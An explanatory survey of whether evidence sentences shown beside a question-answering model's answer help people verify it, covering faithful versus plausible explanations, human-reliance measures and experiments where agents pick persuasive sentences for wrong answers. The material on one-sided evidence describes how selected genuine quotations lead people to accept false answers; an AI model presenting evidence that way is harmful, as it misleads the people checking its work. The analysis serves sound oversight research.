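# Supporting sentences as explanation: does pointing at evidence help people check a model's answer?

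## The idea: showing the text that supports an answer

A question-answering system takes a question, often together with one or more documents, and returns an answer. Language models write fluent answers whether or not the documents support them, so a person who wants to be sure of an answer would ordinarily have to read the documents. Many systems therefore show source material beside the answer, ranging from a single sentence to a link to the whole document. The hope is that people can use it to check the answer faster than by reading everything, and miss fewer errors.

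An invented passage is enough to see how this works:

> (1) The Lenn bridge joins the towns of Harrow and Aldby. (2) The county approved the plan in 1926. (3) Work on the piers began the next spring. (4) A plaque on the east pier gives the opening date as 3 May 1931. (5) The plaque is wrong because a mason carved it early, and then a flood broke the middle pier. (6) The county rebuilt the pier over the winter. (7) The bridge opened to traffic on 12 March 1932. (8) The toll was sixpence for a car. (9) The county dropped the toll in 1950. (10) Lorries have used another crossing since 1994.

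Someone asks when the bridge opened. The model answers "12 March 1932", and the system displays sentence 7 under the answer.

Sentence 7 is *supporting evidence*, which is text from a source that a system shows with an answer to back it up. Supporting evidence can be a passage or a whole document; when it is a single sentence, as here, it is an *evidence sentence*. A *citation* is a marker that points to a source, such as a small number after a claim, and may appear without the supporting text. A *written explanation* is prose the model writes to justify its answer ("a flood delayed the opening, so the date on the plaque cannot be right"). An answer is *checkable* when a person can find out whether it is right with acceptable time and effort.

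### Three claims that come apart

People who recommend evidence sentences may have any of three claims in mind:

1. The evidence can stand in for the full source. Someone who reads only the evidence can answer as well as someone who reads everything.
2. The evidence exposes wrong answers. Someone who sees it accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones.
3. The evidence shows why the model answered as it did.

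When sentence 7 appears under the answer "12 March 1932", all three may be true at once, so they are easy to confuse. Small changes to the example show how they differ.

Suppose the model answers "3 May 1931" and the system displays sentence 4. The quotation is genuine and on topic, but the answer is wrong because sentence 5 corrects the date. A person who sees only sentence 4 will probably accept the answer. Claims 1 and 2 both fail, but claim 3 may still hold, since the model may really have taken the date from sentence 4 and ignored sentence 5. Sentence 4 is *one-sided evidence*, which is evidence selected to support a single answer without regard to the evidence against it. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) describes agents built to pick sentences that support whichever answer they are assigned, right or wrong.

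Now suppose the model answers "1926" and the system displays sentence 2. Nobody could work out the opening date from that sentence, so claim 1 fails again. But the person sees that the sentence is about approving a plan, not opening the bridge, and rejects the answer, so claim 2 succeeds.

Suppose instead that the model gets the year wrong, answers "12 March 1931", and shows sentence 7 underneath. The sentence contains everything needed to answer the question, so claim 1 holds. Claim 2 holds if the person compares the two dates and catches the mistake, but not if they see "12 March" in both places and move on.

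In the last variation, the answer is right and sentence 7 supports it, but the model never used that sentence. The model learned the date from a web page during training, and the system found a matching sentence afterwards. Claims 1 and 2 are still true, but claim 3 is false. The screen looks the same as in the original case, so only tests on the model itself can reveal the difference.

### Plausible and faithful

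*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. A later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was correct. For example, sentence 4 is about as convincing as one sentence can be, but the answer it appears under, "3 May 1931", is false.

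This is why calling supporting text a "proxy for an explanation" is ambiguous. The phrase can mean that the text does for the reader what a convincing explanation would, or that it reports what produced the answer. Evidence for the first meaning is not evidence for the second, and many authors do not specify which they mean.

Claim 2 requires something different, evidence that looks good when the answer is right and bad when the answer is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show that such evidence need not be faithful. In it, a system highlights the words supposedly behind each answer, but it picks random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would soon do better with this system than without it, because highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious, even though the highlights have nothing to do with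 how the model reached its answers. They conclude that better human performance does not indicate faithfulness, and that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility.

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that, for a single isolated decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets a person verify the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's actual grounds. The two positions are compatible because they concern people with different needs. Someone who needs the date of a bridge loses nothing if the model had memorised the date and picked out sentence 7 afterwards, but the judge is relying on claim 3, with legal consequences if it is false.

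Faithfulness is also much harder to establish. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats it as an open problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, and the indirect measures they use instead can give different results across tasks and models.

### From rationales to inline citations

An early neural version of the idea comes from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They wanted a model to justify a prediction by pointing at a few words of its input, which they called a rationale. The words had to be short and coherent, and they had to suffice on their own for nearly the same prediction as the full text. Two networks learn this together. A generator marks each word *x*ₜ of the text with *z*ₜ = 1 (keep) or 0 (drop), and an encoder predicts from the kept words alone. Training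 minimises the expected value of

‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where *y* is the correct output. The first term penalises bad predictions, the second penalises keeping many words, and the third penalises jumping about, so that the kept words form phrases. Nobody tells the generator which words are the right ones. On beer reviews, the better version kept 14% of the words to predict the rating for appearance, and 96.3% of those lay in sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance.

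Here, a rationale is sufficient if it gives a model enough text to make the prediction. The design also gives some reason to consider the rationale faithful, because the encoder receives only that text, although the generator has access to the whole review when selecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating the claim that such designs are "inherently interpretable" as one that still needs testing.

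*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset for automatic fact-checking, had people rather than a model judge whether the evidence was sufficient. Annotators labeled 185,445 short claims as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to settle from it. For the first two labels, they also picked the sentences that justified the verdict, and were told to ask whether those sentences alone would give them strong reason for it. Under this strict rule, "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" does not refute the claim that Shakira is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships. For 16.82% of the claims, annotators needed to combine several sentences.

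FEVER also scored systems on their evidence. The best baseline system labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to return correct evidence where the label required it. For roughly one claim in five, it gave the right label without the right evidence. Part of that gap may be due to incomplete annotation, since regular annotators found about 72% of the usable sentences that expert annotators found without a time limit. The later *Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) therefore checked the extra evidence that competing systems returned and added it to the test set.

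In the same year, *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi et al., 2018) extended sentence-level evidence to questions that need more than one document. Crowd workers wrote about 113,000 questions over Wikipedia paragraphs and marked the sentences they had used as "supporting facts". One question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" came out. A reader has to learn from one paragraph that the musician was Andrew Wood, and from another that he had sung in Malfunkshun. The workers marked five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs.

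HotpotQA brought explanation into the scoring by comparing a model's supporting facts with those chosen by people, which Yang and colleagues describe as a test of the model's explainability. A later paper, *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020), calls the marked sentences "explanations". Agreement with human choices shows that a model can find the sentences people would find. But by Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines, it cannot show faithfulness, meaning that the model actually relied on those sentences, because human labels record what a model *should* have relied on.

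Commercial assistants adopted the display of supporting text but mostly not the scoring. In a user study on checking AI-extracted data, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report that Perplexity and Google link to the original full text, while Elicit, a research tool, shows retrieved passages that closely match the answer. They also note that this matters commercially because policies in law, research and healthcare increasingly make users responsible for the accuracy of an AI tool's output.

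The most fine-grained systems cite individual sentences. Anthropic announced such a feature for developers in *Introducing Citations on the Anthropic API* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who reviewed it on his weblog that January, thought direct quotation from the source was the best protection against invented details. According to Anthropic's current documentation page, *Citations*, the software splits a document into sentences, the model attaches to each claim a pointer to one or more of them, and the software turns the pointer into the exact quoted text and its location. This design guards against misquotation, but it would not have stopped sentence 4 from appearing under "3 May 1931", since that quotation is exact. The interface also does not guarantee a citation for every answer, so Anthropic advises developers who extract data field by field to check that each field has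 one.

### Why checking can be cheaper than answering

The case for showing supporting text depends on answers being easier to check than to find. Fok and Weld compare this to problems in computer science that are hard to solve but easy to verify. One example is colouring a network of points joined by lines, using three colours, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Finding a colouring can require a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one only requires looking at each line once. Similarly, a person may need minutes to find a way through a maze but only seconds to follow a path that someone else has drawn.

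Finding the relevant place in a document often takes the most effort. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) divides the work of verifying a scientific text into several tasks, including locating the evidence for each claim, recovering unstated assumptions, checking that the evidence supports the claim, and keeping track of contradictions. When a supporting sentence is displayed, the reader no longer has to locate the evidence but still has to do the other tasks.

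Checking a text can cost more than generating it when nobody supplies the evidence. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written misinformation, put the average cost of generating an article with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.38 US cents, and the cost of having an AI agent fact-check it at 17.89 cents, 13 times as much. Web searches made up about two thirds of checking costs on average. These figures are for machine checkers, not people, but they give some idea of how much of the cost of checking comes from searching.

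Cheap checking depends on two conditions. The text must suffice to settle the answer, and the person must read it.

Whether the highlighted text is enough to check an answer depends on the question as much as on the text. Fok and Weld contrast two cases that look alike on the screen. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source giving Albert Einstein's birthplace is conclusive evidence for the answer that he was born in Ulm. But highlighting the warm opening sentences of a film review doesn't show that the review is positive, because it goes on to call the film terrible. Questions about absence are even harder to check this way. If someone asks whether the Lenn bridge ever had a tram line, no sentence in the passage can show that it did not. Bad evidence also does not prove an answer wrong. If the system had displayed sentence 2 under "12 March 1932", a person might have rejected a correct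 answer, or gone back to read the whole passage and saved no effort.

The first condition also depends on the source. An evidence sentence can establish what a document claims, but if the document is unreliable, the answer may still be false.

The second condition is about effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats checking as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit. In simplified form, reading the evidence is worthwhile when *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *c* is the effort of reading. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes erred. Explanations reduced *over-reliance*, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, in hard mazes but not in easy ones. In hard mazes,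 the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer paid more.

Text is harder to check than a maze path. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in reading comprehension, working through a model's written explanation can take about as much effort as reading the passage, which they offer as a reason earlier experiments found no benefit. An evidence sentence is usually shorter than such an explanation. It saves perhaps half a minute on a ten-sentence passage, but could save hours on a 200-page report. However, a long report also has far more places for a correction like sentence 5, which the person checking the answer will never see.

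## How the claim is tested with people

A person who sees only sentence 4 of the bridge passage will probably accept the wrong date, but that is a guess until somebody shows the sentence to people and counts. Researchers have done such counting in several ways, and each task bears on only some of the three claims: that the evidence can stand in for the source (claim 1), exposes wrong answers (claim 2) or shows why the model answered as it did (claim 3). Six tasks recur:

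| Task | What the participant sees | What researchers measure | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from the evidence alone | The question and the selected text, without the rest of the source | Share of correct answers | Claim 1 |
| Rate the support | An answer and the text cited for it | Share of answers or citations with support | Part of claim 2, if researchers also know which answers are right |
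| Accept or reject | A model's answers, some of them wrong, with evidence | Accuracy, acceptance rate, error detection rate, time | Claim 2 |
| Answer first, then revise | The question alone, then the model's answer and evidence | How often people switch, and in which direction | Claim 2 |
| Rate trust | A questionnaire during or after use of the system | Agreement with statements about the system | None of the three |
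| Predict the model | The input and the evidence, with the model's answer hidden | Share of correct predictions | At most a small part of claim 3 |

A test of whether people can answer from the evidence alone needs two comparison groups. One group reads the whole source, and its score is the one that people who see only the evidence have to match. The other group sees only the question, to measure how often people answer correctly because they already know the answer or guess well (random guessing is right 25% of the time with four options). The result also depends on who or what selected the evidence, and for what purpose. For example, people shown sentence 4 would score far worse than people shown sentence 7.

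Ratings of support are easy to misread. A careful rater should say that sentence 4 supports "3 May 1931", because it does. Such ratings bear on claim 2 only if wrong answers have support less often than right ones. Raters may also confuse support with truth, which is presumably why Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, placed a reminder above every rating for physicians to keep the two apart.

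Asking people to predict the model's answer is a poor test of claim 3 when they can see the quoted evidence. Anyone who reads sentence 7 can predict the answer, whether or not the model used that sentence, so a correct prediction is little evidence that the person understands the model.

### Accuracy can hide missed errors

Suppose a model gives *N* answers, of which *R* are right and *W* are wrong. A person accepts *r* of the right ones and *w* of the wrong ones. Then:

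- accuracy = (*r* + *W* − *w*) / *N*, the share of answers on which the person decides correctly
- acceptance rate = (*r* + *w*) / *N*
- error detection rate = (*W* − *w*) / *W*

The over-reliance rate is one minus the error detection rate, or *w* / *W*. *Time per item* is the average time a person takes to decide on one answer. Irons and colleagues average it over correct decisions only, so that quick mistakes do not make a method look fast. Even so, time means little without the error detection rate, because a person can finish fastest by accepting every answer.

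Now take two reviewers who check the same 100 answers, of which 70 are right:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 68 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 18 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Acceptance rate | 86% | 62% |
| Error detection rate | 40% | 80% |

Reviewer A correctly accepts 68 answers and correctly rejects 12, while reviewer B correctly accepts 56 and correctly rejects 24. Both make 80 correct decisions, so a study that reported only accuracy would miss the difference between them. A lets through 18 errors and rejects 2 right answers, while B lets through 6 errors and rejects 14 right answers. If a missed error is *k* times as harmful as a needless rejection, the total harm is 18*k* + 2 for A and 6*k* + 14 for B, so B is the better reviewer whenever *k* is above 1. That is surely the case in legal work, where a needless rejection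 leads to some rereading and a missed error may end up in court.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how loose the link between acceptance and accuracy is. With a model that is right 70% of the time and a person who accepts 70% of its answers, accuracy can fall anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which answers the person accepts. They also derive the score to expect from someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all. If *p* is the model's accuracy and *a* the acceptance rate, it is

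*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)

This comes to 64% at reviewer A's acceptance rate and 55% at B's. Both reviewers do better than that, B by a wider margin. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can never expect to beat the model's own 70%, so giving them the final decision gains nothing.

When authors report accuracy and acceptance rate but leave out error detection, the reader can often recover it. Every decision falls into one of four groups (a right or wrong answer, accepted or rejected), and Schoeffer and colleagues solve for all four from the model's accuracy, the acceptance rate and the person's accuracy *f*. Rearranged, their equations give

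error detection rate = ½ + (*f* − *a*) / 2(1 − *p*)

For reviewer A, this gives 0.5 + (0.80 − 0.86) / 0.60 = 0.40, as in the table. The formula also implies that if people's acceptance rate is higher than their accuracy, they caught fewer than half of the errors.

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not get better at overriding wrong advice. They did so 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

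### Answering first, then revising

An accept-or-reject study cannot tell whether the model changed anyone's mind. Someone who already believed the date on the plaque would accept "3 May 1931" from any source, and the researchers would count a case of over-reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore collect an unaided answer first, then show the model's answer and let people revise. They set aside the cases in which person and model agreed from the start and compute two measures from the rest:

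- *relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right, the share in which the person switched to the model's answer
- *relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong, the share in which the person held on to the right answer

A perfect judge would score 100% on both measures. Someone who always defers to the model scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never changes their answer scores the reverse.

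Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. One group saw only the model's verdict, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

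Schemmer and colleagues seem too generous in taking the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. People switched to the model's answer in 28% of cases when its advice was wrong and 30% when it was right, so they mostly kept their first answer regardless of whether the advice was good. With highlights, they switched in about 31% of cases when the advice was wrong and 39% when it was right. This was some improvement, as the gap between the two rates grew from about 2 percentage points to 8.

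The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was higher when explanations included examples than when they only marked important features. But people who saw examples scored lower on relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. One would expect this if examples simply make people more willing to follow the model.

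Having people first answer without the AI has become standard in this research. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measure from behaviour whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them use this design. Schoeffer and colleagues object that people may cling to their first answer because they have committed to it, and that many real decisions include no unaided first step.

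Another difficulty with questions about a document is that a person has to read it to give a serious first answer, so an evidence sentence shown afterwards can't save them any reading. The design suits a physician who can answer from knowledge, but it is a poor fit for someone who wants to check one figure in a 200-page report.

### Trust ratings and proxy tasks

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was practically the same with highlights (4.40 on a seven-point scale) as without (4.45), although relative AI reliance differed by nine points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a moderate correlation (*r* = 0.425) between how much people say they rely on a system and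 how often they follow its advice, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Even a perfect correlation would only mean that people who trust a system more accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known warning about such ratings. Participants looked at 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave its answer and explained it with either four photographs of plates it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

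In one experiment, 183 people did a *proxy task*, which stands in for the work people would really do with the system. They knew the true fat content of each plate of food and had to predict what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's verdicts and explanations.

People doing the proxy task trusted the AI more when it showed similar plates than when it listed ingredients, and 62% preferred the similar plates. They predicted its decisions equally well with either version (64% correct). People making the real decisions trusted the AI more with ingredient lists, and 63% preferred them. Yet when the AI was wrong, these people reached the right answer 63% of the time with similar plates and only 48% with ingredient lists. Their accuracy hardly differed between the two versions when the AI was right, or overall.

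So a team that chose the design real users said they trusted more would have picked the one that let more errors through. Ratings from the proxy task happened to favour the better design, but scores on that task showed no difference between the two. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The explanations were pictures and ingredient lists, so the 15-point gap can't be applied to quoted sentences, though the lesson about method is more general.

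They attribute the difference to effort. People have to study what the AI shows to predict its decision, but when making their own decision they can skip the explanation and accept the AI's verdict. They suspect that many did so when they found the ingredient lists tiring.

In a small follow-up that fits this account, eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, like the people in the proxy task. Speaking aloud may have made them think harder. Having to answer before seeing the model's recommendation may do the same, since Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people decided most accurately under that condition. A researcher who adds this step to measure how people rely on the model may therefore also improve how they rely on it.

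### Choices that decide the result

Two studies with the same task and the same measures can still reach opposite verdicts because of how the researchers set them up.

The measured benefit of an explanation depends on the comparison group. In the food experiment, people without any AI were right 46% of the time, people who saw only the AI's verdict 68%, and people who also saw an explanation 74%. Explained advice therefore raised accuracy by 28 points over no AI, but only 6 of those points can be credited to the explanations. Comparing supporting evidence with the answer alone shows what the evidence adds, while comparing it with the full text shows what people lose by reading less. A group with an ordinary search engine shows whether the system improves on what people would do anyway. Irons and colleagues gave their comparison group the full article, so their experiment doesn't show how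 people would have done with no evidence.

The share of wrong answers can reverse a ranking by accuracy. Suppose reviewers A and B accept right answers and catch errors at the same rates as before, but only 10 of the 100 answers are wrong. A now accepts about 87 of the 90 right answers and catches 4 errors, for an accuracy of 91%, while B stays at 80%. If half of the answers are wrong, A's accuracy drops to 69% and B's is still 80%. The share of wrong answers was 25% in the food experiment and 30% in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. Schemmer and colleagues set it at 50%, although their model was right 86% of the time before they picked the reviews.

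Researchers use so many errors because, if only one answer in fifty were wrong, most people in a 16-item experiment would never see an error. But people also change how much they rely on an AI depending on how good it is. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a study in which participants relied too much on a highly skilled AI and too little on a weaker one. A detection rate measured with many errors may therefore be too optimistic for a system that rarely makes them.

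The source of the errors also matters. Irons and colleagues found that all 15 answers their model had extracted were correct, so they told it to write plausible wrong ones. For a study carried out in Scotland, one of these gave the location as Alberta, Canada. An article about Scottish wildlife is unlikely to contain any support for that. A model's own mistakes can be more like the plaque date, which does appear in the passage, and people may find those harder to catch. Chanda and colleagues showed physicians mistakes that a model had actually made. In 7 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, researchers simulated the AI.

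Some experimenters make sure that people open the evidence, and others leave the choice to them. Irons and colleagues discarded an article's results when a participant had not opened enough of the supporting material, so their figures describe only people who opened the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let 208 crowdworkers decide whether to open it. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which people clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time. If a quarter of people read the evidence and catch 80% of errors, and the rest catch 40%, the overall rate is 50%, but a study that requires reading would report 80%.

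Warren and colleagues had the opposite problem in their pilot, where people read the evidence and ignored the AI. Instead of asking whether a claim was true or false, they then asked people to choose "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research", with a limit of five minutes per claim. This pushes people to consider the AI's output, but a cautious person may now ask for more research even when they think the prediction is right. The pilot participants were also thinking aloud, which may have made them read more attentively than usual, if Buçinca and colleagues are right.

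Finally, most participants are not the people who would use such a system at work. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 relied on novices. Experts may catch an error from what they already know, which makes the evidence look less useful than it would to a layperson. Experts also have more at stake than study participants. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision. In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, people relied less on wrong advice when they earned more for a correct answer, so crowdworkers may check less carefully than a professional who is responsible for the result.

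## People answering from selected sentences alone

In 2019, Perez and colleagues ran two experiments on whether people can answer questions from selected sentences instead of the full source (claim 1). Their software selected sentences for wrong answers as well as right ones, so the results also show how often a genuine quotation leads people to a wrong answer.

### How the agents choose sentences

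The questions came from two collections of English exams for Chinese students. RACE has written passages, such as news articles and stories, and four answer options per question. DREAM has dialogues and three options per question. One option is correct, and the teachers who wrote the exams tried to make the others plausible. The method needs this plausibility. When Perez and colleagues tried SQuAD, a dataset whose answers are short stretches of the passage, their software could only make a case for the right answer.

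The method uses a *judge*, here a question-answering model, and one *agent* for each answer option. The judge takes passage sentences *S*, a question *Q* and the options *A*, and gives each option *i* a probability *p*(*i* | *S*, *Q*, *A*). The agent for option *i* is a program that looks for the sentences that would maximize this probability if the judge received them instead of the passage.

Trying every combination of sentences would take too long, so the agent adds one at a time. If *E*(*i*, *t* − 1) is the set it has after *t* − 1 turns, then at turn *t* it adds the sentence with the number

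*e*(*i*, *t*) = argmax over *e*′ of *p*(*i* | {*S*(*e*′)} ∪ *E*(*i*, *t* − 1), *Q*, *A*)

The agent tries adding each sentence of the passage in turn to those it has already selected, runs the judge each time, and keeps the sentence that gives option *i* the highest probability.

Suppose the options for the Lenn bridge question are "12 March 1932", "3 May 1931" and "1926". The agent for "3 May 1931" runs the judge ten times, once per sentence. If the judge gives that date a probability of 0.9 after sentence 4 and less than 0.4 after any other sentence, the agent picks sentence 4. The formula doesn't penalise it for leaving out sentence 5, which corrects the date. The agent also doesn't need to be given the right answer.

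A *search agent* carries out this procedure exactly. A *learned agent* is a model trained to predict the result without running the judge. Perez and colleagues built three learned agents, which predicted the search agent's choice, the judge's probability *p*(*i*), or the change in that probability. They suspected that search agents sometimes find sentences that sway the judge for no good reason. For a question about the former name of the Yueyang Tower in China, search agents found two sentences that each made the judge favour a different wrong name without being evidence for it. Learned agents may be less prone to this, because such quirks are hard to predict.

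The judges ranged from word-matching formulas to BERT, a language model from 2018. One formula, TFIDF, compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight. Another, fastText, compares the average meaning of the words. With the full passage, the judges answered between 30.4% and 69.4% of RACE questions correctly.

### One sentence for one answer

In the first experiment, people saw a question, its options and a single sentence picked by the agent for one of the options, then chose an option. Perez and colleagues used 100 test questions from each dataset and collected five answers for each question-option pair, or 2,000 answers per agent on RACE and 1,500 on DREAM. They also had three annotators pick the strongest sentence for each option by hand.

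The table shows how often people chose the option that the sentence was meant to support. The "reliability" columns are calculated from the paper's results, as explained below, and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Who picked the sentence | RACE, option right | RACE, option wrong | RACE, reliability | DREAM, option right | DREAM, option wrong | DREAM, reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
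| No sentence | 52.5% | 15.8% | 52.5% | 43.3% | 28.4% | 43.3% |
| Search agent using fastText | 74.2% | 24.7% | 50.0% | 75.6% | 24.5% | 60.7% |
| Learned agent predicting *p*(*i*) | 74.6% | 31.1% | 44.4% | 77.3% | 36.3% | 51.6% |
| Human annotators | 75.1% | 30.4% | 45.2% | 84.9% | 33.5% | 55.9% |

On RACE, the learned agent that predicts *p*(*i*) was the most persuasive. People chose its option 42.0% of the time overall, compared with 25% when they saw no sentence and 41.6% when annotators had picked the sentence. It did best on questions that only require matching words (47.0%) and worst on ambiguous ones (34.3%).

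The selected sentences raised the share of people who chose the right answer from 52.5% to 74.6%, but they also roughly doubled the share who chose a given wrong answer, from 15.8% to 31.1%. If choosing an option counts as accepting it, the error detection rate fell from 84.2% to 68.9%.

Should someone trust an answer more after reading a sentence and agreeing with it? Perez and colleagues don't calculate this, but their table allows a rough estimate. Assume that agents support each of the four options equally often, as in the experiment, so that the supported option is right a quarter of the time. Then, among the cases in which people chose the supported option, it was right in

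0.25 × 74.6 / (0.25 × 74.6 + 0.75 × 31.1) = 44.4%

The same calculation gives 52.5% for people who saw no sentence, so on RACE they were right more often than people who agreed with the agent.

This calculation pools all questions and people. It doesn't give people's overall accuracy, because the table doesn't show whether those who rejected a wrong option then picked the right one or another wrong one. Their overall accuracy could be anywhere between 19% and 70%.

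A useful question-answering system would also be right more than a quarter of the time. If it were right 70% of the time, the same figures would give a reliability of 88.6% without a sentence and 84.8% with one, which is a smaller drop. The estimate is probably generous, because it assumes that a model's mistakes are no more tempting than the average wrong exam option.

On DREAM, reliability instead rose from 43.3% to 51.6%. The learned agent's sentences raised the share of people choosing a right option by 34 points and the share choosing a wrong one by 8.

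Part of the difference may come from how well people can guess. Without a sentence, the calculation returns people's accuracy, and 52.5% is very high for questions with four options and no passage. In *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020), people who guessed the answers to 648 RACE questions without the passage were right about 39% of the time. If the guessers in the earlier study had done no better than that, 44.4% would be an improvement. The 52.5% comes from only 100 questions, so its standard error could be as large as 5 points. The drop on RACE is therefore less certain than the rise in the number of people who chose wrong answers.

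Some exam questions can be answered from their wording alone. One RACE question asks which statement about deserts is not true, and one option is "There aren't any living things in the deserts." The judge chose it no matter which sentence of the passage it received, presumably because sweeping statements in exams are usually false, a cue that people can use too.

RACE also has questions with faulty answer keys. Berzak and colleagues had three people check each question, and for 18.3% of the questions all three said there was not exactly one right answer. When a sentence leads someone to an option marked wrong on such a question, the sentence may be good evidence and the key may be wrong.

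Comparing the selectors with each other avoids the problem of the guessing rate. On RACE, sentences picked by human annotators led to almost the same results as those picked by the learned agent, with a reliability of 45.2%. The main problem is therefore the task rather than the agent's lack of skill. Anyone asked to find the best sentence for a given answer, right or wrong, will produce one-sided evidence that people will often believe.

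The fastText agent was less persuasive overall than the learned agent, but on both datasets people who agreed with it were right more often. It was nearly as good at supporting right answers but clearly worse at supporting wrong ones. On DREAM, people chose a wrong option less often after reading the sentence the agent selected for it (24.5%) than after reading nothing (28.4%), perhaps because a poor sentence made the option look weak. For checking answers, a selector that fails to support wrong ones is more useful than one that finds convincing sentences for any answer.

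### One sentence for every answer

In the second experiment, people saw all the agents' sentences together. One RACE question asks what causes many big fires, and the options are a cigarette, the fires themselves, dry grass and people's carelessness. According to the passage, carelessness causes many big fires, but a lighted cigarette can start a fire, and sometimes a fire starts on its own. People who saw only one agent's sentence chose that agent's answer, while those who saw all four chose carelessness, the correct answer.

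Perez and colleagues call this setting a "free-for-all". In the formula, they replace *E*(*i*, *t* − 1) with the set of sentences that all agents have chosen so far, so that each agent can respond to the others. But in the experiment with people, each agent chose only one sentence. No agent had chosen a sentence before that turn, so each picked the one it would have picked alone. The agents never responded to one another, unlike the two sides in debates with quotations.

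Some agents picked the same sentence, so people read an average of 3.3 sentences out of 18.2 on RACE and 2.4 out of 12.2 on DREAM. Five people answered each of the 100 questions. Their accuracy was:

| What people read | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |
| Sentences from the best agents | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Sentences picked by human annotators | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Sentences most similar to the question (fastText) | 69.7% | 79.1% |
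| Sentences most similar to the question (TFIDF) | 69.2% | 77.5% |
| First sentences of the passage | 61.8% | 68.5% |
| No sentences | 52.5% | 43.3% |

Perez and colleagues conclude that people kept 90% of their full-passage accuracy while reading about 20% of the passage. This overstates the result, because people who read nothing kept 64% on RACE. A fairer measure is how much of the gain from reading the passage the selected sentences preserved. Reading the whole passage raised accuracy on RACE by 29.8 points, and reading only the sentences the agents selected raised it by 20.7, or 69% as much. On DREAM the share was 81%.

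People who read the agents' sentences made one and a half times as many errors on RACE as people who read the full passage (26.8% against 17.7%), and more than twice as many on DREAM (16.2% against 7.0%). That increase may be acceptable for a quick first look, but it is a lot to accept for skipping about 15 sentences when the purpose of reading the evidence is to avoid errors.

Most of the benefit on RACE did not depend on the agents. Showing people the sentences most similar to the question, selected without using the answer options, raised accuracy to 69.2% with TFIDF and 69.7% with fastText. The best agents added another 3.5 to 4 points. Treating the 500 answers per method as independent gives a standard error of about 3 points for such a difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

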